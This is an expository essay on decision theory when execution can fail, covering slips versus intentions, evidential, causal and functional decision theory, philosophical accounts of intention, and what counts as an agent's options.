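# Intended and Observed Action in Decision Problems with Unreliable Execution

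## Decisions that may not be carried out: the basic model

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and values. In its standard models, choosing and acting are a single step, so the act an agent picks always occurs. But people and machines do not always do what they decide to do. Suppose a woman who works on the third floor steps into a lift, reasons correctly that she should press 3, and decides to do so, but presses 4 by accident. A theory of rational choice must specify whether it evaluates the press, the decision to press, or something earlier.

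Four parts of the episode need separate names. Deliberation is the weighing of reasons before a choice. It ends in an intention, which is what the agent has decided to do, before anything can disturb its execution. The executed action is what her body (or, for a machine, its hardware) does. It is called the observed action when someone treats it as evidence. The outcome is whatever follows, in this case a wasted minute on the fourth floor. A slip occurs when the executed action differs from the intention.

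Psychologists who study error make a similar distinction. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason (2008) asks whether the person had a prior intention, then whether the actions went as planned, and then whether they achieved what the person wanted. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, while one who applies the wrong dosing formula, as he meant to, has made a mistake. The action alone may not show which of these happened. *Reducing number entry errors* (2010) gives the example of a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, which the user may have typed to inflate an expenses claim, or because they picked up the wrong receipt or hit the wrong key.

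Evidence also suggests that the intention remains distinct while the wrong movement is under way. *Feature binding and error commission* (2026) reviews studies showing that when people err, the correct response is active alongside the one they carry out, and that corrections follow so quickly that people seem to have selected them already. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) noted from everyday reports that people catch many slips as they make them, and similarly concluded that something must monitor behaviour separately from whatever selects and executes it.

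The model needs four variables. I is the intention, A is the executed action, and U is the value of the outcome to the agent. R stands for disturbance: R = 1 when something interferes between intention and movement (a habit, a twitch, a flipped bit in a robot's memory), and R = 0 when nothing does. With two buttons to choose from, let A match I when R = 0, and let A be the other button when R = 1. The slip probability r is then

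P(A differs from I) = P(R = 1) = r.

I and R affect A, and A affects U. In some problems R also affects U directly, because whatever produced the slip is good or bad in itself.

Cognitive scientists already simulate people this way. Kieras and Meyer (2026), in *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, modelled a task in which people search a display and press one key if a target is present and another if it is absent. Their simulated person forms an intention to press one key, then presses the other with a fixed probability of 0.014, taken from the average false-alarm rate in the human data. Errors seem to be more common in typing. Bagherzadeh and Tehranchi (2026), in *AI-augmented ACT-R modeling in real interfaces*, counted 3.35 corrections per hundred keystrokes when people entered spreadsheet formulas and 6.28 when they typed words, though these counts leave out slips the typist didn't correct.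 Their simulated typist detects a slip by comparing the character it sees on the screen with the one it intended to type.

### What the action reveals about the disturbance

An agent's credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. Her conditional probability P(X | Y) is her credence in X supposing Y is true, and it equals P(X and Y) divided by P(Y) if P(Y) is above zero. The probability of R conditional on what someone did can be very different from its probability conditional on what she intended.

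Suppose that in 1,000 mornings the woman in the lift means to press 3 on 950 and means to press 4 on 50, when she has a meeting upstairs. Let r = 0.02 whichever button she intends. On average she slips on 19 of the 950 mornings and on 1 of the 50. She therefore presses 4 on 68 mornings, 49 of them on purpose and 19 by accident. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence given a cause into the probability of the cause given the evidence, yields

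P(R = 1 | A = 4) = P(A = 4 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) / P(A = 4) = 0.95 × 0.02 / 0.068 ≈ 0.28.

A colleague who sees her press 4 should put the chance of a slip at 28%, but one who learns only that she meant to press 4 should leave it at 2%, because slips in this example are equally likely whatever she intends. If the colleague sees her press 3, a slip is very unlikely, since only 1 of the 932 presses on 3 is a slip. Anyone who knows both I and A knows for certain whether she slipped.

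The 28% depends heavily on how often she means to press 4. If she meant to press it on only one morning in a thousand, a press on 4 would have about a 95% chance of being a slip. If she meant to press each button equally often, the press would give no information about R, and the figure would stay at 2%. An action that the agent almost never intends is strong evidence of a disturbance.

All this assumes that R is independent of I, which is a simplification. Reason stresses that errors are not random but take recurrent, predictable forms. Norman describes setting out for the fish shop along a route almost the same as his route home, missing the turn, and arriving home without fish. Habit could cause a similar slip in the lift. Suppose there are still 20 slips in total, but 15 of them fall on mornings when the woman meant to press 4 and pressed 3 out of habit. Learning that she meant to press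 4 now raises the probability of a slip to 15 in 50, or 30%. Seeing her press 4 raises it only to 5 in 40, or 12.5%. So an intention can also be evidence about R if the disturbance is more likely to affect some intentions than others. From here on, independence is the default because it is simpler to reason with.

### Conditioning and intervening

To condition on A = 4 is to take the press as a piece of news and to revise every belief that bears on it, including beliefs about its causes. An intervention, written do(A = 4), sets the variable from outside and cuts its links to its usual causes. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the exact definition. Write the joint probability of all the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. For the lift this is

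P(I, R, A, U) = P(I) × P(R) × P(A | I, R) × P(U | A, R).

To intervene on A, delete the factor P(A | I, R), which describes how intention and disturbance produce the press, and write the chosen value wherever A appears in the remaining factors. P(R) is still there, untouched. So

P(R = 1 | do(A = 4)) = 0.02, whereas P(R = 1 | A = 4) ≈ 0.28.

The intervention is like a stranger taking the woman's hand and pushing it onto the button, so the press is no evidence about her plans or her coordination. The difference between conditioning and intervening disappears for I. Because R is independent of I, the probability of a disturbance stays at 2% whether we condition on I = 4 or set I = 4.

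Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, argues that choices should be based on the second kind of probability. Someone who chose using ordinary conditional probabilities would avoid the doctor to lower their chance of being seriously ill, since people who visit doctors are ill more often, and would tamper with a barometer to prevent a storm. Many philosophers accept these examples but deny that they refute the use of conditional probabilities, for reasons that depend on what the agent already knows about herself.

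### Three theories of choice

The expected value of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that the woman needs to reach the third floor and that going to a wrong floor delays her by 60 seconds. Pressing 3 causes no delay, while intending to press 3 has an expected delay of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 seconds. Even in this simple case, the expected delay depends on whether the theory ranks movements or intentions as options, and this choice matters more in harder cases.

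Three theories compete over which probabilities should do the weighting. With E for expected value, and F for the output of the agent's decision procedure, they recommend the a that maximises:

- evidential decision theory (EDT): E[U | A = a]
- causal decision theory (CDT): E[U | do(A = a)]
- functional decision theory (FDT): E[U | do(F = a)]

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) states the three in essentially this form, with a further term for whatever the agent has observed. EDT ranks an option by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. CDT ranks an option by the value it can be expected to bring about, and ignores correlations that the option does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as one between auspicious and efficacious acts. Not all causal theorists use the do notation. Allan Gibbard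 and William Harper, who distinguished the two theories in 1978, used the probability that a state would obtain if the agent performed the act. The different versions of CDT agree in ordinary cases.

FDT intervenes on the agent's reasoning rather than on her bodily movement. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet both must give the same answer to the same sum. An agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if her procedure gave a certain output, and she lets everything that depends on that output change with it, including other people's models of her. To do this, she needs a map of how the rest of the world depends on the output of a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory method for drawing such a map, which they call perhaps the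 largest open problem for the theory.

The standard case for telling the theories apart is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both.

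Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Under CDT, the contents of the box are already fixed. If p is the agent's credence that the box contains the $1,000,000, setting A does not change p, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking one. FDT gives the same values as EDT for a different reason. The prediction is based on a model of the agent's procedure, so setting F changes both the prediction and the act.

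| Theory | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |
| CDT | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | both boxes |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |

The predictor need not be nearly so good. With these prizes EDT favours one box as soon as her reliability passes 50.05%.

People who take one box point out that nearly everyone who did so left with a million. People who take both reply with a thought experiment that Wolfgang Schwarz sets out in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. In it, a friend who wants the agent to do well can see inside the opaque box. Whatever she sees, she will advise taking both. On this view, one-boxers are rich because they faced a full box, much as business-class passengers are rich for reasons other than their choice of seat. Philosophers remain divided. In a 2009 survey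 of 931 philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

EDT and FDT give the same answer to Newcomb's problem but different answers when the correlation does not come from anyone modelling the agent. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under the simple form of EDT, the agent should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT and FDT both allow smoking, since neither the act nor the output of the decision procedure affects who has the lesion. Defenders of EDT answer that an agent who notices her own craving already has evidence of the lesion, and that smoking gives her no more.

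Schwarz attributes to Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour the suggestion that everyone should compute expected value with conditional probabilities, and that EDT and CDT differ only over whether the agent's act counts as an intervention. If that is right, the two sides share a standard of rationality and disagree about what kind of event a choice is. The suggestion is harder to apply when execution can fail, because an agent might count as intervening on her intention without intervening on her movement. The usual formulas use a single term for the act, so they don't distinguish the intention from the movement. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent's surroundings might modify its algorithm and lead it to take actions it had not planned, but they set this possibility aside to study planning.

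In most everyday choices, these distinctions don't matter. If execution is perfect, r = 0 and the action is always the one intended. Suppose also that nothing correlates with the action except what the action causes. Observing the action then provides no evidence about the background state of the world, which Everitt and colleagues call s. So P(s | a), which EDT uses to weight the possible states, equals P(s), which CDT uses. FDT has no copies or predictors to take into account, so setting the procedure's output amounts to setting the act. Yudkowsky and Soares write the result as a chain of equalities: E[U | A = a] = E[U | do(A = a)] = E[U | do(F = a)].

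The theories can disagree even when execution is perfect, as they do in Newcomb's problem, and slips do not always make them disagree. Suppose that a disturbance matters only because it leads to the wrong button. EDT and CDT then give each press the same value as before. FDT ranks outputs of the procedure, each of which leads to the wrong button with probability r, so the gap in value between two options is multiplied by 1 − 2r. In the lift problem, the gap falls from 60 seconds to 57.6, and the order of the options stays the same as long as r is below one half. The order can change when the disturbance matters in its own right, as in the cosmic ray problem, where evidence of a slip is bad news whichever button the agent has pressed.

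## What an intention is, and whether a slip is an action

A model with separate variables for the intention and the executed action assumes that an agent can intend one thing while her body does another. Elizabeth Anscombe described what goes wrong in such cases in her book *Intention* (1957), using an example recounted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man fills his basket from a shopping list while a detective follows him and lists what he takes. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine, the detective has made a mistake in judgement and should correct his list, whereas the shopper has made a mistake in performance and should correct the basket.

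Anscombe's two kinds of mistake correspond roughly to what Reason calls mistakes and slips. When the woman in the lift means to press 3 and hits 4, there may be nothing wrong with her beliefs or her intention, and the mistake is in what she does. An intention therefore helps to cause a movement and is also the standard by which the movement counts as right or wrong. *Slips, Thoughts and Actions* (Felix 2015) defines a slip as an error in performance in which the agent violates her own governing intention.

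### Intending without expecting to succeed

Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. Slips make this puzzling, because a woman who believes she is pressing 3 while her finger is on 4 doesn't know what she is doing. Many readers conclude that the knowledge Anscombe had in mind is independent of what happens. Ozaltun argues that this is a misreading.

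Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, denied that acting intentionally requires such knowledge. In his example, a man presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible carbon copies, but isn't confident that he is succeeding. If all ten are legible, he has made them intentionally. Davidson thought that intending to do something in the future likewise doesn't require believing that one will succeed.

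The philosopher Paul Grice had argued that a person who intends to do something must believe that he will do it. In his example, a man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that the police will be questioning him that afternoon and he may be in prison by the evening. Grice thought the man should have said he intended to go if he was not in prison. Davidson replied that such conditions could be added endlessly, since the man might also change his mind or be stopped by something else, and that a listener learns almost nothing from "I intend to go if nothing prevents me." Davidson added that reasons for intending differ from reasons for believing. An approaching squall gives a sailor a reason to shorten sail, but it is not in itself a reason to believe that she will.

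Bratman (1984) gives an example involving a slip in *Two Faces of Intention*. He intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home, but he doesn't believe that he will, because he knows he tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle. If he can intend to stop without believing that he will, the probability of the intended action given the intention can be well below one.

Intending an outcome may require some minimum chance of success. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, note that it sounds strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win, or that a doctor intends to cure a patient whose chance of remission is 30%. "Hopes" sounds better in both cases. But winning the lottery and curing the patient depend largely on things outside the agent's control, so these examples don't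 show that someone with a severe tremor, whose finger usually goes astray, cannot intend to press a button.

### Intentions as commitments in plans

Bratman argues that intentions are parts of plans, and that an intention is not a belief that one will act, a strong desire to act, or any combination of the two. People settle in advance what they will do, sometimes by picking between options that attract them equally, and then arrange their other activities around the choice. A plan is useful only if the agent can carry out all of it, so intentions must fit together in a way that desires need not. Someone may want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend both. Bratman calls a person's intentions strongly consistent if she could fulfil all of them while all her beliefs were true.

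Bratman uses this requirement to attack what he calls the Simple View, which holds that anyone who does something intentionally must intend to do it. In his example, an ambidextrous man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying in each to guide a missile into a target that is difficult to hit. There is a reward for hitting either target, but he knows that the games are linked and will both shut down if he is about to hit both targets. Trying for both is still sensible. If he has a 20% chance of hitting each target, independently, playing one game gives him a 20% chance of the reward, while playing both gives him 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

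Suppose the player hits target 1, by skill and in the way he was trying to. He seems to have hit it intentionally, so under the Simple View he intended to hit it. But he was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he must have intended to hit that one too. Since he knows he can't hit both, these intentions are not strongly consistent, and he would be irrational to have them. Yet he has done nothing irrational. Bratman concludes that the player intended to hit neither target, although he tried to hit each and hit one intentionally.

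A defender of the Simple View could reply that the player intentionally hit only "one of the two targets", which he could consistently intend. Bratman accepts this description of someone who fires a single shot at two neighbouring targets. In the linked games, however, the player guides one hand by watching only target 1, and he stops because he sees that he has hit it. A defender might instead allow the player to have inconsistent intentions for the sake of the reward. Bratman answers that the player doesn't need them, because he can pursue the reward by trying to hit each target.

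*On trying to save the simple view* (2006) cites a different kind of evidence against the Simple View. In cases involving moral considerations, people are much more likely to judge that someone brought about an effect intentionally than that he intended it. This finding supports Bratman's conclusion about the ordinary concept of intentional action, but it doesn't test his argument from consistency.

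If Bratman is right, a failed attempt is not always a slip. When the player misses target 2, his attempt to hit it fails, but the miss does not violate an intention because he did not intend to hit it. Perhaps he intended only to try. This raises the question of whether a decision theory should rank attempts rather than movements.

Some philosophers deny that there is any state for the variable I to represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention describes a deep opposition between theories that use a mental state of intention to explain intentional action and theories that do not. *Disjunctivism about Intending* defends a theory of the second kind, on which someone who acts with the intention of pressing 3 is either intentionally pressing 3 or performing a failed version of that action, and the two cases share no state of intention. If so, the variable I could not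 have the same value on a morning when the woman succeeds and a morning when she slips. The evidence that people's correct response stays active while they make an error favours a shared state, though an active motor response need not be an intention. A decision theorist could also let I stand for the decision, an event that comes before the press in both cases.

### Which movements are someone's acts

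The press on 4 may be something the woman did or something that happened to her. Davidson illustrated this distinction with three ways a man might spill his coffee. He may spill it on purpose, spill it while meaning to spill what he thinks is tea, or spill it because someone jiggles his hand. Davidson counts the first two as the man's actions, but not the third. In the second case, the man meant to spill the contents of his cup, and the contents were coffee, so his spilling the contents and his spilling the coffee were a single event. He did it intentionally under the description "spilling the contents of his cup" but not under the description "spilling the coffee".

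Davidson counts a person as the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under at least one true description. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain, who is Polonius, so killing Polonius is Hamlet's action, though not an intentional one under that description. Errors often pass this test. Someone who misreads a sign is still intentionally reading it, and an officer who sinks the *Bismarck* believing it to be the *Tirpitz* has intentionally sunk the ship he aimed at.

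Many everyday slips are therefore actions. If the woman in the lift mistakes the 4 button for the 3 button, she intentionally presses the button in front of her. But a movement is not an action merely because it happens during one. Davidson considers a man who trips over the edge of a rug on his way to the dining room. The man is walking intentionally, but the trip is not part of that intentional walk and is not an action. He does trip himself, though, because the trip is caused by his intentional step, which is an action.

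### The climber

In Davidson's view, for an action to be intentional under a description, the agent must have a desire and a belief that give her a reason for the action, and these must cause it. He then described a case in which both conditions hold and the movement is still an accident. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his grip loosens, although he never chose to let go and didn't do it intentionally.

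The climber in this version has no intention to let go, but giving him one doesn't solve the problem. Suppose he decides to let go on a count of three, and the decision makes his hands shake so badly that he drops the rope on two. His intention caused the movement he intended, but the drop is still an accident. Davidson anticipated a similar repair and pointed out that adding a further want, to loosen his hold, doesn't settle how that want caused the loosening.

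The philosopher David Armstrong proposed that the causes must follow the steps of the agent's practical reasoning. This deals with the case of a gunman who misses his victim but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death, because the gunman's plan didn't include a stampede. In the climber's case, the causal chain goes wrong between his mind and his hands, and Davidson despaired of specifying how attitudes must cause an action there. Brewer's more exact diagnosis is that the climber's belief and desire cause his grip to loosen, but it makes no causal difference that they are also reasons for loosening it. *On deviant causal chains* maintains that no general criterion is needed, and applies Davidson's test by looking for a description under which the climber's loosening of his hold is intentional. That may give the right verdict, but only if the person applying the test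 can already recognise an intentional action.

Defining slips as mismatches between intention and movement also excludes the climber. In the simplest two-button model, every disturbance produces the wrong press. Suppose instead that a disturbance sends the finger to either button with equal probability. If r, now the probability of a disturbance, is 0.02, we should expect about 20 disturbances in 1,000 mornings but only about 10 slips, because on the other 10 mornings the finger lands on the intended button by luck. Even when the intention and the press match, the probability that a disturbance occurred is 10/990, or about 1%.

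### When a stray particle moves the hand

Suppose the woman intends to press 3, but a particle from space disturbs the nerve signals to her hand, so that it presses 4. If her hand was at rest and the particle alone set it moving, there is no description under which she pressed the button intentionally. The press is then a mere event, like the spill when someone jiggles the man's hand. She has not made a mistake in performance either. If a stranger drops margarine into the shopper's basket, the basket no longer matches the list, but the shopper has not performed badly.

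The case is harder if she was already reaching for 3 and the particle diverted her finger. She reached intentionally, but her attempt to press 3 failed. Whether she also pressed 4 depends on which effects of her reach count as her actions. Davidson holds that if a person's action causes a result, bringing about that result is also her action. In his example, a man in Paris puts down a coin that turns out to be a drachma instead of a franc, and so provokes some slang from the newsagent. Provoking it was his action, though he didn't intend it. By this rule the woman pressed 4, since her reach helped to cause the press. But the man with the coffee was presumably holding his cup on purpose, which also helped to cause the spill, and Davidson denies that he was the agent. Reconciling the two verdicts requires saying how large a part the agent's own movement must play. The more the particle determines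 where her finger lands, the more the press resembles the coffee spill.

A cosmic ray might also push her finger onto 3, the button she intended, and she would then resemble the climber. If the ray struck early enough to change her decision, the press would match her intention and would not be a slip. Whether a press is a slip can therefore depend on where in the agent the ray strikes.

None of these labels changes the probabilities. A colleague who sees her press 4 has the same evidence of a disturbance whether or not he calls the press her act. The label matters in a theory that ranks acts, because if the press is not her act, it is hard to count it as taking one of her options.

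### Two formal definitions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use causal models to define intended actions and intended outcomes separately. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) also uses causal models, but defines only the intentional causing of outcomes. An intended movement and an intended outcome can each occur without the other. The woman might press 4 by accident and still reach the third floor because a colleague presses 3, or she might press 3 correctly in a faulty lift that takes her to the fourth.

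The original lift case, in which every disturbance causes the wrong press, is enough to compare them. As before, r = 0.02 and reaching the wrong floor delays her by 60 seconds, so the expected value is −1.2 for deciding on 3 and −58.8 for deciding on 4.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define an agent as having intended an action if she performed it, had at least one alternative, and could expect at least as much value from it as from any alternative. If the press is the action, pressing 4 is worth −60 and pressing 3 is worth 0, so she did not intend to press 4. This verdict is right, but the definition doesn't depend on what she had decided. If both floors suit her equally well, and she decides on 3 but presses 4 by mistake, the two presses are worth the same, so by this definition she intended the slip. An intention in Bratman's sense would settle such ties.

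The climber poses a related difficulty because he may well prefer to let go. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that he had no alternative when he let go, so the definition does not count the action as intended. Applying the definition therefore requires already knowing which movements were outside the agent's control.

Their definition of intended outcomes has two steps. First, the agent intends to affect the floor if guaranteeing the floor would remove her reason for deciding as she did. Deciding on 4 is worth −58.8. If the floor were fixed, on every morning, at whatever deciding on 3 would have produced, the value of deciding on 4 would rise to −1.2. That equals the value of deciding on 3, so she intends to affect the floor. Second, she intends to bring about the best result that she thinks her decision might have, which is reaching the third floor. Neither step depends on what happens after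 she decides, so she intended to reach the third floor even on a morning when she slips.

Ward and colleagues apply a similar test to particular settings, or possible states of the background facts (here, a morning with or without a disturbance). They look for a smallest set of settings in which guaranteeing the result of deciding on 3 would make deciding on 4 at least as good as deciding on 3.

| Mornings on which the floor is guaranteed | Value of deciding on 4 | At least as good as −1.2? |
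|---|---|---|
| None | −58.8 | No |
| Only those with a disturbance | −60 | No |
| Only those without a disturbance | 0 | Yes |
| All | −1.2 | Yes, but the set is larger than necessary |

The woman therefore intentionally causes her arrival at the third floor on mornings without a disturbance, and does not intentionally cause her arrival at the fourth on the other mornings. This is sensible, but the definition covers only outcomes that occur in a given setting, so it leaves out what she was aiming at when she slipped. Hal Ashton, who has proposed definitions of intent for algorithms, requires that intent not depend on success. Ward and colleagues adopt this requirement and argue that their definition meets it because the model represents the agent's beliefs rather than reality. That works if the woman never considers that she might slip, because she then succeeds in every setting of her model.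 But if she knows that r = 0.02, her model includes a setting in which she fails, and under the definition she does not intend to reach the third floor in that setting.

Using settings helps when luck can improve the outcome. Suppose that on 1% of mornings the lift takes everyone to a free breakfast, whichever button they press, and that the woman would like this best. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, she intends to bring about the breakfast, because it is the best possible result, and does not intend to reach the third floor. Ward and colleagues make this objection using the example of a recommender system whose best possible result is a user who falls asleep with the app still running. Their own definition does not count the breakfast as intended, because it would happen whatever she decided.

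Ward and colleagues also offer a test for observers who cannot inspect an agent's beliefs. The observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply the test to a program that had learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went on to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. If execution is unreliable, a single changed movement is weaker evidence because it might be a slip, and an observer would need repeated trials to learn what the agent was disposed to do.

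Both accounts of intended outcomes still have a problem with the climber who decides to let go of the rope on three but drops it on two. If he had decided to hold on, his hands would not have shaken and the other man would not have fallen. The fall depends on his decision and is the result he wanted, so it is an intended outcome under either definition. Ward and colleagues say explicitly that their notion is distinct from intentional action. The definitions identify the outcomes for which an agent made her decision, but not whether her body carried it out in the right way.

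## What an agent chooses between: movements, attempts or decisions

Suppose a hiker comes to a ravine. Landing on the far side is worth 10 to her, falling in is worth −100, and walking round is worth 5. If landing on the far side is one of her options, it wins, because 10 is more than 5. But she cannot simply land. She can jump, and her jumps succeed nine times in ten, so a jump is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1,

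and she should walk. Jumping would be worth more than 5 only if she succeeded more than about 95.5% of the time.

The hiker's beliefs and values are the same in both calculations, and only the list of options differs. Most theories of choice take such a list as given, and *Options as mentalia* (2026) notes that philosophers have written little about what belongs on it.

### Action omnipotence

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, argued that the standard theory works only if the agent can perform each of her options without fail. He called this assumption action omnipotence. The standard theory calculates an act's expected value by supposing that the agent performs it, which excludes the possibility that she tries and fails. A high risk of failure therefore doesn't lower the act's expected value.

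Pollock argues that the problem remains even if the theory is limited to simple bodily movements, leaving out feats like crossing a ravine. Suppose someone offers you $10 to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 to wiggle your right one, which is paralysed and may not recover by then. Wiggling the right finger is worth $100 and wiggling the left is worth $10, so on the standard calculation you should choose the right finger however unlikely it is to recover. But the sensible choice depends on the probability p that it recovers. Trying to wiggle the right finger is worth $100 × p, which is more than $10 only if p is above 10%.

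Replacing EDT with CDT does not solve the problem. Setting the landing by intervention gives 10, just as conditioning on it does, because in both cases the hiker has landed.

A fear of paralysis can also distort the choice when nothing depends on the movement. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, considers someone who is nearly sure that he can raise his arms but gives some credence to being paralysed, or to being a brain in a vat with no arms. Suppose his credence in paralysis is 1%, paralysis is worth −1,000, and the effort of raising his arms is worth −1. If he raises them he isn't paralysed, so raising them is worth −1. Not raising them leaves the possibility of paralysis open, so it is worth −10 or less. He should apparently raise his arms, then, although doing so would not make paralysis any less likely. Treating the movement as an intervention avoids this mistake, since the probability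 of paralysis stays at 1%. But it still assumes that he is certain to make a movement that he may be unable to make.

### From acts to attempts

It is better to rank attempts, counting everything that might follow from them, than to use the simplest repair, which multiplies the value of an act by the probability of succeeding at it. For the hiker, this repair gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she should still jump, but it leaves out the harm from falling if she tries and fails. Pollock makes the same point about someone who hurts his back trying to lever a boulder out of the ground.

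Treating attempts as the options works well for the ravine and the paralysed finger, but an agent may be unable even to try. Pollock imagines that he shows you a wooden block, burns it in an incinerator, and asks you to paint it red. You can't try to paint it because you believe the block is gone, and you couldn't try even if he had only tricked you into believing that. If the block had burned but you believed it was in front of a set of paint sprayers, you could try to paint it by switching them on. Because you always decide some time before you act, you can't be certain when you decide that you will later have the beliefs, the plan and the materials that trying requires.

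This leads to a regress. The reason for replacing acts with attempts was that an option should not be something the agent might fail to do. But she might also fail to make the attempt. If the same reasoning applies again, the option must be trying to try, and she might fail at that too. Either the series never ends, or at some point the possibility of failure no longer disqualifies an option. In the second case, a defender of ordinary acts can ask why the series should not have stopped at acts.

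Pollock doesn't look for an act that is immune to failure. He builds the risk of being unable to try into the evaluation. Suppose you will receive $10 whatever you do. Doing A brings a further $10, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it, though you would certainly succeed if you tried. Doing B brings a further $1 and is certain to work. Multiplying the totals by the probability of being able to try gives 0.5 × $20 = $10 for A and $11 for B, which is the wrong way round, because it discounts the $10 that you will get anyway. A should be worth an extra $5 and B an extra $1. The formula is therefore

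value of choosing A = P(can try A) × (E[U | try A] − E[U | do nothing, and can try A]).

The last term is calculated on the assumption that the agent can try A, because being able to try may itself be good news. Pollock's example is turning a $20 note round in your hand, which is pointless, when your only chance of having one is to win it in a lottery. Anyone who can try this has $20, but the turning adds nothing, and the formula correctly gives the act a value of zero.

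Pollock then proves that the formula ranks acts in the same order as the expected values of policies of the form "try A if you can, and otherwise do nothing". In the example, the policy for A is worth 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $10 = $15, and the policy for B is worth $11. So in his view, choosing an act means adopting such a policy. This view covers the case where an agent makes a choice and later finds that she can't carry it out. The case where she may be unable to adopt the policy at all is harder, because the formula has no term for that failure.

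### Acts that only change probabilities

In *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965, Richard Jeffrey instead treated acts as propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. He counted a proposition as an act if the agent could make it true if she pleased. The hiker cannot make it true at will that she lands, so landing is not one of her acts. David Lewis later similarly defined an agent's options as the most specific propositions that she can make true at will.

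Such definitions need a further restriction. Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, points out that anyone who can raise her hand can also make it true that she raises her hand and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This is more specific than raising her hand, but she has no control over the extra detail. The same difficulty affects choices when the agent doesn't know the detail. In another of Schwarz's examples, you find a bush whose berries look like blueberries but may be poisonous. If they are blueberries, you can make it true that you eat a blueberry. But if eating a blueberry is the option, its value doesn't reflect the risk of poison.

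Jeffrey also allowed for acts that make no proposition certain. He described a marksman who shoots at a distant target and controls his aim but not whether he hits. On this account, the marksman chooses an assignment of probabilities to a set of possible results. For the hiker, jumping is the assignment of 0.9 to landing and 0.1 to falling, which is worth −1. For the man who may be paralysed, the choice might assign 0.99 to his arms going up and 0.01 to their staying down. This account doesn't require a special class of acts that never fail, so no regress begins.

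Schwarz thinks Jeffrey's account, which treats an option as an assignment of probabilities, is close to the truth but incomplete. The usual formula for expected value uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the option, and one can't condition on an assignment of probabilities in this way. It is also unclear where the probabilities come from. Suppose a robot gives a command to move left an 80% chance of working, then lowers this to 50% when it learns that the floor is probably slippery. On Jeffrey's account, the robot now has a different option, although it would send the same command to its motors. To work out the new probabilities, it needs to represent the command separately from the movement, and Jeffrey's account doesn't provide a way to do this.

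### Ranking decisions

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that an agent's options are the decisions she can make at the time. He is interested in what people ought to do given what they believe. Someone who gives a friend with a headache what she has good reason to think are painkillers does as she ought in this sense, even if the pills turn out to be rat poison. Judgements of this kind are supposed to guide the agent, show whether she deserves criticism, and help others predict what she will do if she is rational. Hedden concludes that an option must meet three requirements:

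- Ability: the agent can do it.
- Belief: she believes that she can do it.
- Supervenience: anyone with the same beliefs and desires has the same option.

He tests rival accounts of an agent's options on Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She is able to wade across, and that would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. If her options are whatever she can in fact do, she ought to wade, and it would be fair to criticise her for turning back, which seems wrong. If her options are whatever she believes she can do, an overconfident hiker ought to wade across a creek that would sweep her away. Requiring both ability and belief doesn't work either. Suppose instead that Jane knows she can cross, while a twin with exactly the same beliefs and desires faces a stronger current and is mistaken. Wading would then be an option for Jane but not for the twin, even though neither could tell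 which situation she was in.

Decisions seem to work better as options because Jane and her twin can both decide to wade. Hedden supports this with Bratman's view of intention, on which a person can decide to do anything unless she believes she would fail. Her beliefs then determine which decisions she can make, so anyone with the same beliefs has the same options.

Ranking decisions also makes it possible to count the effects of deciding. In Hedden's example, you would like to stay at home on Sunday, but you believe that God punishes people who decide to skip church and forgives people who oversleep. Let staying at home be worth 10, church 0 and the punishment −100. If you usually miss church by oversleeping, the chance that you decided to stay at home, given that you stayed, might be only 5%. Staying at home is then worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is more than church, but deciding to stay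 at home is worth 10 − 100 = −90. The relevant figure is −90, since you cannot choose to stay at home without deciding to.

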